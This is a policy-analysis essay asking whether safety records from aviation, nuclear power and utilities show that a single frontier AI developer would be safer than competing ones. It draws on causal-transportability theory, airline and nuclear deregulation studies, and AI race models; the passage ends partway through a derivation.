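# How far industry safety records apply to a single AI developer

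## The argument from industry safety records to a single AI developer

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Several companies now compete to build such systems, but some writers on AI policy have proposed that only one organisation should. This single developer could be a company, a state project or an international project, so long as it alone has the permission or the means to build frontier AI. Supporters of the proposal expect better protection against theft, wider sharing of profits and greater safety, because a developer without competitors could take its time.

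Civil aviation, nuclear power and the utilities are cited as evidence for that hope. These industries have few operators, or only one in a given area, and regulators have counted their accidents for decades. The argument from their records to AI has five steps.

1. A developer gains a great deal by arriving before its rivals, so competing developers cut safety work to save time.
2. A single developer would have no rivals.
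3. A single developer would therefore lack this reason to cut safety work.
4. Industries with few operators, or only one, show how operators behave in that position, and they have become very safe.
5. So a single developer would build frontier AI more safely than several competing ones.

Race pressure is the gain from arriving before a rival, which rewards speed over safety. Step 3 removes race pressure, but it leaves open whether the developer has other reasons to cut safety work, such as cost or a government's deadline, and whether it would spend the extra time on safety at all. Step 4 has to settle both questions, and it uses safety records to do so. A safety record consists of an industry's accidents, its near misses (events that could have caused an accident but did not) and its exposure, which is the amount of operation the record covers, measured in flights for an airline, reactor-years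 for a nuclear plant and perhaps deployments for an AI developer. Such a record supports step 5 only if its findings carry over, meaning that the causes that produced them in that industry also operate in AI development.

### Proposals for a single developer

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, has developed one proposal into a draft treaty. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people do, and more cheaply. Intelsat is the international organisation that the United States and other governments set up in the 1960s to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. A companion study, Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*,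 cites it as proof that several countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. Intelsat is therefore a precedent for how to organise such a project, and has little to do with accidents. It is also a slightly awkward precedent for a monopoly because, as Forethought recounts, the United States created it partly to prevent the telephone company AT&T from having a monopoly.

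Under MacAskill's scheme, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would found the project together with a few countries essential to the supply of advanced chips, such as the Netherlands and Japan. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (a measure of total training computation). The project would hire one or more companies to do the work, and it would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so as to stay decisively ahead. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

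The monopoly need only be short-term. It is meant to give the developer "breathing space" during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research itself. MacAskill thinks that pauses of only a few months each could be very valuable. He expects far more labour to go into safety once AI systems can do the research, so he values time after that point more than time before it. For the same reason, he would accept a project that brings AGI forward, provided that its developers could then pause and resume development.

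He holds all this tentatively. Compared with well-regulated private companies, he thinks a monopoly is likely to reduce racing, but he sees a danger that power will be concentrated and abused, and he worries about bureaucracy and bad decisions. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has grown more hesitant since he first wrote the note. He now gives more weight to the possibility that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone will be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. The second possibility bears directly on step 1, because if companies have to make their systems safe to sell them, rivalry is less of a threat than the argument requires.

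Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider a narrower question in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project* (2024). They grant that merging the Western projects would reduce racing between them, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could slow several projects down without a merger. Competition can also improve safety: companies scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and build safer products where customers want them and can tell the difference. Hadshar and Davidson do not claim to know whether competition helps or harms safety overall.

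A single Western project would still have a rival in China, which complicates step 2. A merger might lengthen the American lead by pooling Western computing power, which would leave more room to go slowly later. But China might centralise in response, and a project set up to beat China could find it politically hard to pause when pausing mattered. Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect very unclear. Their best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", mainly because it concentrates power, and partly because it removes rivals who could expose malpractice. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

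Neither of these notes goes beyond step 3. They discuss what race pressure does and what its absence might do, without relying on the accident rates of airlines or power stations. A defender of a single developer can likewise drop step 4 and argue only that the race is the danger and that a single developer would end it. This argument would not be refuted if no industry's safety record carried over, but the defender would have no evidence of what an operator does once the pressure has gone, and would have to fill the gap in step 3 from theory or from the design of the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) relies on design, proposing internal auditors in addition to the usual government oversight, and a team, separate from those who manage the risks, to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint in development. The same limit on evidence applies to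 critics, since someone who cites a careless utility to show that monopolies grow careless is also applying a finding from one industry to another.

### How researchers use the nuclear and CERN comparisons

Researchers compare AI with older technologies often enough that there is now a secondary literature on the comparisons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and sorts them by the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is software, hard to detect, largely in private hands and useful across the whole economy. Hatz replies that several uses of the comparison don't require close similarity.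 Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, draw warnings from schemes that failed or would fail if applied to AI, and cite the radical plans of the 1940s to make it easier to discuss equally radical plans now.

The argument from safety records differs from those uses because it transfers a result directly, and Hatz herself says that direct transfer requires close similarity. The works on domestic regulation come closest to this argument, since they cover nuclear power and civil aviation, among other fields. But the lessons she reports from them concern risk management, oversight, liability and incident reporting, not the number of operators.

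One episode in the review does involve a single operator. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations after the war, would have given an international organisation a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, by one account because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. The organisation never operated, so it left no safety record. Hatz also cites works in her review that caution that history supplies no direct counterfactuals and that the nuclear case is a sample of one.

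CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, is the other favourite model, but proposals for a "CERN for AI" differ on what it would do. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found numerous overlapping and competing descriptions. It distinguishes five concepts and suggests comparing their value using Porter's five forces, a business-strategy tool for analysing competition. Brundage describes one version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He likens present AI development to a world in which each building is made by one person who lacks the expertise and time to do it well, while prize-winning architects warn that a construction mistake could kill everyone. A group could build something safer by working together. This argument rests on pooling skill, so it would hold even if race pressure were harmless. Anyone who cites CERN's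 reputation for safety therefore has to say which kind of organisation they mean, and whether it would be the only one building frontier AI.

### Four conditions

Whether an industry's safety record applies to a single AI developer depends on the conditions that produced the record or made it visible. Four of these conditions matter most. Each is a matter of degree, and an industry can resemble the developer in one but differ in the others.

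When an airliner crashes, most of the dead are usually the airline's own passengers and crew, and the airline loses an aircraft and some future business. External harm, by contrast, falls on people who neither own the developer nor buy from it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats the important risks of AI development as external because they endanger all of humanity, not only the states developing it.

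After most industrial accidents, somebody survives to investigate, and the industry changes a part or a procedure and continues operating. An accident is irreversible if nobody can restore the previous state or make a corrected second attempt. The most extreme example is human extinction, which Finke lists among the risks that states might want an agreement to reduce. A smaller example would be the release of a dangerous model that copies itself until nobody can recall it.

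Calculating an accident rate requires a record of accidents, or at least near misses, and enough exposure to divide them by. An operator with a new kind of system may have neither for the failures that people fear most. It might instead offer a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The absence of accidents so far would be part of that evidence, and would be stronger evidence the more the system has been used.

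Finally, a comparator is another operator doing similar work, whose results help show whether the first is performing well. A water company can be the only one in its city and still have dozens of comparators elsewhere. Some regulators use them systematically in yardstick competition, judging or paying each firm by the results of similar firms. A single developer of frontier AI would have no comparators anywhere, or at least none that its overseers could examine.

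### When a causal finding carries over

The claim that a policy worked in one place differs from the claim that it will work in another, and much of the philosophy of evidence-based policy is about how to get from the first to the second. Cartwright (2011), a philosopher of science, considers the simplest method, induction, which infers from the white swans seen so far that the next swan will be white. This requires many swans from many places, and also a reason to think that the property generalises from observed cases to new ones. The charge of the electron does, so a single good experiment covers every electron, while bird colour sometimes does. Generalising about causal connections is risky, because many of them depend on complicated interactions among whatever else is present.

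Her later paper *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) gives two conditions for a policy that worked in one setting to work in another. The policy must be able to play the same causal role in both, and its support factors, the other things it needs in order to work, must be present in the new setting. A match, for example, lights a fire only where there is oxygen. If a lack of rivals made some utility safer, it probably did so together with an inspector who understood the plant, a court that could award damages, and managers who lived downwind. Anyone who applies that result to a single AI developer has to show that these factors, or equivalents, are present there too.

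Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) asked how anyone could check this. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi 2019) sets out Steel's two challenges. One is that source and target nearly always differ in ways that matter, and they can differ at three levels. The same factors may be present in different proportions. A factor may act with a different strength, or even in the opposite direction, as when extra lessons help pupils in one school and stigmatise them in another. Or part of the mechanism may be missing. For example, losing customers after an accident disciplines an airline, but customers cannot leave a developer that is the only seller.

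Steel's other challenge is the extrapolator's circle. To show that the target resembles the source, one may have to learn so much about the target that the source becomes redundant. Someone who had observed a single AI developer long enough to know that it behaves like a well-run utility would no longer need the utility's safety record to judge the developer.

Steel's solution is to compare only the stages of a mechanism that any effect must pass through, as close to the outcome as possible. His example is aflatoxin B1, a mould poison that causes cancer in several animal species, and the question was whether it also does so in people. Khosrowi doubts that the method can do what policy usually requires. In the aflatoxin case, researchers had already observed both the exposure and the disease in humans and wanted to know whether one caused the other. Forecasting the effects of an untried policy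 is harder, and he argues that the statistical data economists prefer cannot show whether the two populations are similar enough. He suggests that economists may also need qualitative evidence. Having a single AI developer is an untried policy, so the analysis has to be mostly qualitative, checking for each mechanism whether the cause is present.

When the causes are the same and only their proportions differ, there is an exact answer. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of a given age in both cities, then

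$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

In this formula, x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group, and do(x) means that the experimenters set the treatment rather than observing who took it. The star marks New York. The formula weights the effect that the trial found in each age group by that group's share of New York's population, then adds up the results.

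The formula depends on choosing the right z. Suppose the researchers had recorded language proficiency instead of age, and that proficiency tends to go with age but has no effect on how people respond to treatment. If New Yorkers are just as old as Angelenos but learn languages earlier, reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that the correct formula depends on the causal story and cannot be determined from the statistics alone. The label "regulated industry" may well be like language proficiency, in that it goes with safety in some places because of other things that tend to accompany regulation.

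An invented example shows how the formula applies to a safety record. The treatment is concentration, in which one operator replaces several, and z is who gets hurt. Suppose that concentration cuts accidents that hurt customers by 20 per cent and raises accidents that hurt outsiders by 10 per cent. In the source industry, 80 of every 100 accidents hurt customers and 20 hurt outsiders. For the AI developer, 10 hurt customers and 90 hurt outsiders.

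| | Accidents with several operators | Accidents with one operator | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source industry, customers hurt | 80 | 64 | −20% |
| Source industry, outsiders hurt | 20 | 22 | +10% |
| Source industry, total | 100 | 86 | −14% |
| AI, customers hurt | 10 | 8 | −20% |
| AI, outsiders hurt | 90 | 99 | +10% |
| AI, total | 100 | 107 | +7% |

Concentration made the source industry 14 per cent safer, but the same effects make AI 7 per cent more dangerous. Applying the 14 per cent figure to AI would lead to the wrong conclusion that concentration makes it safer, even though every number in the industry's record was correct. With these effects, concentration increases danger once outsiders are the victims in more than two thirds of accidents.

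The calculation works because both kinds of accident occur in the source industry. Now suppose that 40 of the 100 AI accidents are irreversible, a kind the source industry has never had, and that the other 60 divide between customers and outsiders as before. Concentration increases those 60 to about 64. For the remaining 40, the formula requires an effect that nobody has measured. The total falls by about 16 per cent if concentration halves them, but rises by about 24 per cent if it increases them by half. More years of data from the source industry would not help to choose between these figures.

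Statisticians call the missing requirement positivity, or overlap. It means that every condition that occurs in the target must also occur in the source. *Transportability without positivity* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) describes a clinic that wants to know whether texting patients an offer of a home test kit for sexually transmitted infections leads to more testing than texting them about walk-in testing. In the only trial, 53 per cent took a test after the offer of a kit and 21 per cent after the walk-in message, but all the participants were men, and 57 per cent of the clinic's patients are women. The gap can also be a combination of traits, such as Hispanic women with a history of both amphetamine and benzodiazepine use in one application in *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025). Likewise, each of the four conditions might occur in some industry without all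 four ever occurring together.

Zivich and colleagues describe three ways to proceed. The clinic can restrict the question to men, which gives a sound answer but not to its original question. It can ignore sex and use the men's results for the women. Or it can model the women's response from outside knowledge, such as other studies or expert judgement, and carry the uncertainty through to the result. Zivich and colleagues point out that the first two options also amount to models that assume the difference between men and women is exactly zero, although the third looks the most speculative.

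All three approaches have counterparts for a single AI developer. One can ask only about accidents that hurt the developer's customers and that the developer survives, treat irreversible accidents as ordinary ones, or use outside knowledge to reason about how an operator without rivals would handle them. In their own test, Zivich and colleagues found that only the modelling approach answered the clinic's question accurately, and only with a carefully chosen model. They could check this because the original trial had included women, whose data they had set aside, but no comparable data exist for a single AI developer.

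## What the aviation, nuclear and utility records show

### The size of each record

Aviation has by far the largest of the three records. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026) counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, among 38.7 million commercial flights in 2025. It reported one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016 and one for every 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025, so the rate fell by a little over a third in about a decade.

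| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Average 2021–2025 | Average 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights (millions) | 36.1 | 37.9 | 38.7 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Accidents | 42 | 54 | 51 | 44 | 48 |
| Accidents per million flights | 1.16 | 1.42 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 1.31 |
| Fatal accidents | 1 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Deaths on board | 72 | 244 | 394 | 198 | 208 |

Annual figures still vary widely, even with this much exposure. Two crashes, Air India 171 and PSA Airlines 5342, caused more than three quarters of the deaths on board in 2025. The overall accident rate has barely changed in ten years, but inflation hides some improvement. IATA counts an event as an accident if the damage exceeds $1 million or a tenth of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. It has not raised the dollar figure since 2005, so less severe damage now qualifies.

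The world average also covers very different operators. Over the last five years, African airlines had 9.37 accidents per million flights and North Asian airlines had 0.18. The gap is also wide for jets alone (5.37 against 0.14), so it is not only due to African airlines' greater use of turboprops, which have a higher accident rate than jets worldwide, though not in every region. IATA also found that states had completed only 63 per cent of the accident reports they owed for 2019 to 2023, and only 19 per cent in Africa. People who cite aviation's safety usually mean the airlines with low accident rates and the authorities that supervise them.

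Nuclear operators have accumulated more than 20,000 reactor-years in 36 countries, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*. The association, which represents the industry, counts three significant accidents. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half the core melted, but the containment held. At Chernobyl in 1986, an explosion and fire killed two people immediately, and radiation poisoning killed 28 more within three months. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, a tsunami disabled the cooling and three cores melted. The association attributes no deaths there to radiation.

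Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is about one per 6,700. With so few events, the rate depends heavily on what one counts, and counting melted cores instead gives five, or one per 4,000. The higher rate is more than twice the 1 in 10,000 that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows as the calculated frequency for a reactor design, although Chernobyl's reactor did not meet American criteria. If accidents happen at random and at a steady rate, three accidents are compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a true rate between one per 2,300 reactor-years and one per 32,000, a roughly fourteenfold range. The same calculation for the roughly 31 fatal airline accidents since 2021 gives between one per 3.9 million flights and one per 8.2 million, a roughly twofold range.

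The aviation and nuclear records both leave out the work that most resembles building a new AI system. IATA excludes test flights, and the World Nuclear Association's reactor-years cover only commercial operation. The Association separately mentions about ten other core melts, mostly in military or experimental reactors. These exclusions make sense for passengers and power customers, who don't use prototypes. But a frontier developer spends much of its effort on systems that nobody has operated before, and the accident rate of a mature design in routine service may be a poor guide to that work.

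Gas and electricity networks have no accepted worldwide accident rate, because national definitions differ. In the United States, pipeline operators must report any release of gas that kills someone, puts someone in hospital, causes costly damage or exceeds a set volume, and analysts divide the number of reports by miles of pipe. Electricity regulators mostly publish how often customers lose power and for how long. These figures measure reliability, which can improve while safety gets worse. For example, a company that keeps a line live through a dry windstorm improves its outage figures but raises the risk of a fire. California therefore requires its large utilities to report fires their equipment starts. These statistics are useful for comparing companies within a country, but they can't be combined into a single rate comparable to aviation's.

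### Profit and airline accidents

These totals don't show why the operators became safe. The argument for a single developer depends on whether an operator will spend spare money and time on safety, and the closest evidence concerns airline profits.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She modelled the expected number of accidents for airline i in year t as

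$$E(n_{it}) = D_{it}\exp(X_{it}\beta)$$

Here D is the number of departures, in thousands, and X is the set of the airline's characteristics: its profit margin in the previous year, the average length of its flights, its experience, its share of foreign flights and whether it was an Alaskan carrier. The coefficients β measure how much each characteristic raises or lowers the accident rate. Separate terms for each year account for changes common to all airlines, such as better aircraft. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident costs money, so a low margin in the same year could be a result of the accident rather than a cause.

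An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had 7.4 per cent fewer accidents the following year. For a typical airline of the early 1980s, this would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate falls just short of statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. But when Rose compared each airline only with its own long-run average, the effect became larger and clearer. This counts against the explanation that some managers are good at both profit and safety.

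The effect came mainly from the smaller airlines. For the largest, Rose found no clear relation between profit and accidents. She suggests that large airlines find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American safety regulator, watches them more closely. The largest airlines also reported more incidents, hazardous events that stop short of an accident, when their profits were higher. This may reflect reporting as much as danger, since careful airlines may report a larger share of what goes wrong.

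A single AI developer would presumably be large, well funded and closely watched, like the airlines whose profits made no visible difference to their safety. Rose's result is good evidence that an operator short of money may cut back on safety, and a monopoly might remove that danger. But the result is only weak evidence that a well-funded operator becomes safer as it grows richer.

A later study by Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, compared the profits of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 with each airline's profit target. According to BYU's account, airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 per cent deviation from the target, in either direction, lowered the likelihood of an accident by 7 per cent. The risk was highest close to the target, where a small saving could decide whether the airline met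 it. Madsen doubted that anyone consciously cut safety spending to meet a profit target.

If he is right, the target matters as well as the shortage of money. A developer without rivals would still have targets. A state project, for example, may have a budget year, a promised demonstration or a minister's deadline to meet, and an almost finished system creates the same temptation as an almost reached profit goal. But the finding concerns profits at competing airlines, so applying it to a government's milestones means guessing that the same mechanism is at work.

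### American airlines before and after 1978

Until 1978 the US Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could fly a route and what they could charge. Congress then abolished most of these controls, and many people feared that price competition would make airlines cut maintenance and training. If limits on competition had been keeping airlines safe, accidents should have risen afterwards, or at least fallen more slowly.

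*Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reviewed evidence that airlines did not become less safe after deregulation in 1978. Accident rates stayed close to the downward trend of 1955 to 1977, though they ran slightly above it from 1987 to 1990, the last four years of Rose's data. Barnett and Higgins calculated that a passenger's risk of death on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Oster and Zorn sorted accidents by cause, because skimping on safety should affect some causes more than others. At the established airlines, accidents due to equipment failure fell by 71 per cent, against 54 per cent for accidents overall. Kennet followed the maintenance histories of 42 jet engines and found that airlines waited longer between workshop visits after deregulation, but the engines were no more likely to shut down.

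It is unclear whether competition from new airlines made flying more dangerous. In Barnett and Higgins's figures, the death risk after 1978 was 1 in 11.8 million flights on established carriers and 1 in 870,000 on new ones. But the figure for new airlines rests on three fatal accidents, one each at three of the 19 entrants, which is too few to settle the question. Studies of accidents of all kinds mostly found entrants no worse than established airlines. Evans put the entrants' accident rate at less than half that of established carriers, which he thought might be due to closer scrutiny of newly certified airlines.

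*Plane Crashes and Public Policy*, a chapter published by the Brookings Institution, also reports that most economists conclude deregulation improved airline safety or left it unchanged. The limits of the comparison matter more here than that result, because Congress deregulated fares and routes while the FAA went on regulating safety. At about this time, the FAA tightened its rules on pilots, training and maintenance for commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes. Their passenger death rate more than halved between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Better technology was also reducing accidents throughout. The airline record therefore can't show how the same competition would have affected safety under a weak regulator.

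There is also a reason why competition might make little difference to airline safety in either direction. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, writes an airline's expected safety cost per flight as

$$ESC(S) = e(S) + (1-S)D$$

where S is the level of safety, 1 − S is the probability of a crash, e(S) is the cost of prevention and D is what a crash costs the airline. Prevention becomes steadily more expensive as S rises. The total is lowest where one more unit of prevention costs as much as the crash losses it avoids, and an airline would be foolish to provide less safety than that. To take invented figures, if a crash costs the airline $1 billion, a measure that removes a one-in-ten-million risk is worth $100 a flight.

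Most of this calculation would be the same for a monopolist. The main exception is the part of D that comes from passengers switching to a rival, and in Rose's review that loss appears short-lived after a crash. Competition could raise safety above the minimum if passengers paid extra for it. Savage argues that passengers cannot tell which airline is safer, so airlines gain little by being exceptionally safe, and statisticians usually cannot distinguish the records of similar airlines in the same region. The minimum depends on D, which includes only the losses the airline bears. If half the damage fell on people the airline never had to compensate, the $100 measure would be worth only $50 to it.

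### American nuclear plants under new owners

The American nuclear industry offers a sharper comparison because only some of its reactors changed owners. Until the late 1990s, utilities with regulated prices and, typically, protected territories owned the country's reactors. After several states opened their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the reactors to independent companies that had to sell power at market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety changed at the sold and unsold reactors over the same years. This difference-in-differences design removes trends that affected the whole industry. It assumes that safety would have changed in parallel at the two groups without the sales.

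Safety did not worsen at the sold plants and probably improved. Hausman (2014) reports fewer initiating events (unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction), fires and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure for workers. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare. Her explanation is that a running reactor earned large profits at market prices, so its owner lost a great deal whenever a safety problem forced a shutdown. A utility whose regulator let it recover its costs through customers' bills had less to lose from an outage.

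Ownership also became more concentrated. Most utilities had owned only one or two reactors, but the three largest companies came to control more than a third of American nuclear capacity. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) found that deregulation and consolidation together were associated with a 10 per cent increase in operating efficiency, mainly from fewer and shorter outages. Karney's replication, *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019), confirmed the gain in output with more years of data. Specialist firms with many reactors did well, which a supporter of a single developer could cite as evidence. But the sold plants changed owners, joined larger fleets and became subject to market prices at nearly the same time, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

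The safety result has held up less well than the output result. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalyzed initiating events after correcting what they regarded as errors in data and method. The effect of the sales became much smaller and less significant, and it was no longer significant when they ended the data before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to the issues they raised in *Comment*. It seems that nobody has found evidence of harm from the sales, but the evidence of improvement, at least in initiating events, depends on choices of data and method that specialists dispute.

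Initiating events are a peculiar measure in any case. Since they interrupt generation, an owner who is paid for output has a direct reason to prevent them, and this reason need not extend to dangers that leave the plant running. Hausman says plainly that her data cannot measure the risk of catastrophe, which she can only presume to move together with the smaller events. She also says that the mechanism relies on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant, and that it might fail at a plant near the end of its life, where the owner has few future profits to protect. (Limits on liability for a nuclear disaster weaken the owner's incentive further.)

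The nuclear result counts against the case for a single AI developer, because reactors moved from regulated monopoly towards competition and, by the available measures, became no less safe. But it does not show that competition between AI developers is harmless, since the power companies were competing without a race. A power company gains nothing by producing a megawatt-hour before its rival does. It competes on cost, and an unsafe reactor costs it money by shutting down. An AI developer under race pressure can lose ground if it stops to fix a problem.

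### Why the studies reveal little about monopoly

Each of these studies compares degrees of competition, or degrees of profit, among several operators under one national regulator. American airlines faced limited competition before 1978, but they did have rivals. The utilities that kept their reactors were monopolies in their own territories, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could compare them with dozens of others. The data include no case in which one organisation ran the whole industry. Extending the trend to a single operator assumes that going from a few operators to one is no different from going from many to a few. But when only one operator remains, the regulator has no other operator to compare it with, and customers have no alternative.

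Savage explains why the many routes served by only one airline cannot fill the gap. An airline uses the same pilots, aircraft and maintenance staff across its network, so it chooses one level of safety for all its routes. Passengers on a route without competition therefore get the level chosen for the whole business, most of which may face rivals.

National monopolies are the other place to look, and they bring new differences with them. *Airline Safety*, a comparison from 1979, covered 18 American domestic airlines and 40 international flag carriers, and rated the American group's record excellent in absolute and relative terms. Many flag carriers were then their country's only international airline. They also flew other routes, from other airports, under other authorities, and any of these could account for a worse record. Individual operators that had an industry or a territory to themselves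 range widely:

- Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility for much of northern and central California, pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started the Camp Fire of 2018.
- Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), long the regional monopoly around Tokyo, admitted in 2002 that it had falsified reactor inspection records, and ran Fukushima Daiichi when the tsunami struck.
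- Electricité de France (EDF), which operates all of France's power reactors, has had no accident as severe as Three Mile Island.
- Aeroflot, for decades the Soviet Union's only airline, had many fatal crashes, and the authorities kept a number of them out of the press.
- The Soviet nuclear industry ran Chernobyl, and the state concealed the 1957 explosion of a waste tank at its Mayak plutonium works for decades.

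EDF has run many reactors for a long time without a disaster as a sole operator, but this does not show that being the sole operator helped. EDF and the Soviet ministries used different reactor designs and answered to different political systems, and TEPCO built on a coast exposed to tsunamis. Because the five cases vary in all these ways, they cannot isolate the effect of having no rivals. They show at most that monopoly by itself guarantees neither a good safety record nor a bad one.

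Concealment is another difficulty, because a sole operator may control much of the evidence about itself. Bizet (2017) studied significant safety events at French nuclear stations, using differences in how closely local bodies monitored each plant. Closer monitoring made managers comply better with reporting rules but had no effect on the care they took over safety. A rise in reported incidents at a French plant may therefore reflect only closer monitoring, and few reported incidents at an unmonitored monopoly are hard to interpret for the same reason.

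### The three industries against the four conditions

Aviation's advantages are unusual even among dangerous industries. *Plane Crashes and Public Policy* quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who observes that aviation's victims are "neither hidden, random, nor delayed" and can include influential people. He adds that the repeated cycle of take-off, cruise and landing gives airlines precise experience of failures. Bystanders make up a small enough share of deaths that IATA's headline toll counts only people on board, though some do die, as when Air India 171 crashed into a medical college's hostel.

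Nuclear power departs from this pattern in who gets hurt. The immediate deaths at Chernobyl were among plant workers and firefighters, but the fallout crossed borders and reached people who had no dealings with the plant. Fukushima Daiichi is an even clearer case of harm to outsiders. TEPCO sent the plant's electricity to the Tokyo region, while the people who had to leave their homes near the plant lived in another company's territory. Gas and electricity networks fall in between, because people who live beside a pipe or power line are often customers too, but they cannot choose another network.

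| Condition | Civil aviation | Nuclear power | Gas and electricity networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main victims | Passengers and crew | Workers in small accidents; neighbours and distant populations in large ones | Workers and people living near pipes and lines, many of them customers |
| Recoverability | The airline loses an aircraft; investigators can usually find the cause and flying continues | The operator loses the reactor and land may stay contaminated for decades; other reactors can continue | Deaths and local destruction, sometimes of whole towns; the company can rebuild the network |
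| Length of record | Decades, now with nearly 40 million flights a year | Seven decades and over 20,000 reactor-years, but only three severe accidents | Decades of frequent small incidents and occasional disasters, with definitions that vary by country |
| Available comparators | Hundreds of airlines | Operators at home or abroad; some countries have only one | Similar companies in other territories |

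## Race pressure and harm to outsiders under a single developer

A developer has reason to take risks if it is racing rivals, and also if other people will bear most of the loss when something goes wrong. Merging all the developers into one would end the race. The merged developer would also take its former rivals' potential losses into account, because those losses would now be its own. But outsiders would be as exposed to harm as before.

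The industry records provide little evidence of how much each of these effects matters, because none of the three industries had a race to remove. Economists instead have models, which show what follows from stated assumptions but not whether those assumptions hold.

### A race in which safety costs only the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI, and later work builds on this model. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

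Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams run a 50 per cent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 per cent risk. If two teams are only half as hostile, the risk disappears. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that reducing the number of teams usually helps, and they suggest encouraging groups to merge.

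A single team in this model would choose perfect safety, because the model assumes that the only downside of safety is a lower chance of winning. With no rivals, the team gives up nothing by being perfectly safe, so harm to outsiders doesn't affect its choice. Studying how that harm matters requires a model in which delay has some other downside.

### Three labs, a common rule and a monopolist

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes that cost by discounting money that arrives later. The paper models the period between the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab devotes a fixed 5 per cent of its computing power to safety research, chooses what share to use for making its AI more capable, and serves customers with the rest.

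Slower development gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also means everyone lives with each dangerous system for longer. In Gan's baseline, the first effect is larger. If researchers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add danger, and neither competing nor coordinated labs would slow down. The benefit of ending a race therefore depends on what researchers learn in the extra time.

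Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard H, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, or a probability of about 11 per cent. V is the amount by which H falls if all N labs take a month longer. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all of them.

1. If the lab alone takes a month longer, the industry's hazard falls by V/N, because its research carries one Nth of the danger. The lab counts what this saves for its own stake and ignores what it saves for the others.
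2. The month costs the lab a fraction r of its stake through discounting. It also costs κ(N − 1)π/N through worse odds of winning a commercial prize. Here π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds.
3. The lab accepts the delay if the saving is at least as large as the cost. Multiplying both sides by N gives

$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

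If a common rule makes every lab wait together, no lab's odds change and the full saving V counts. The condition is then just V ≥ r.

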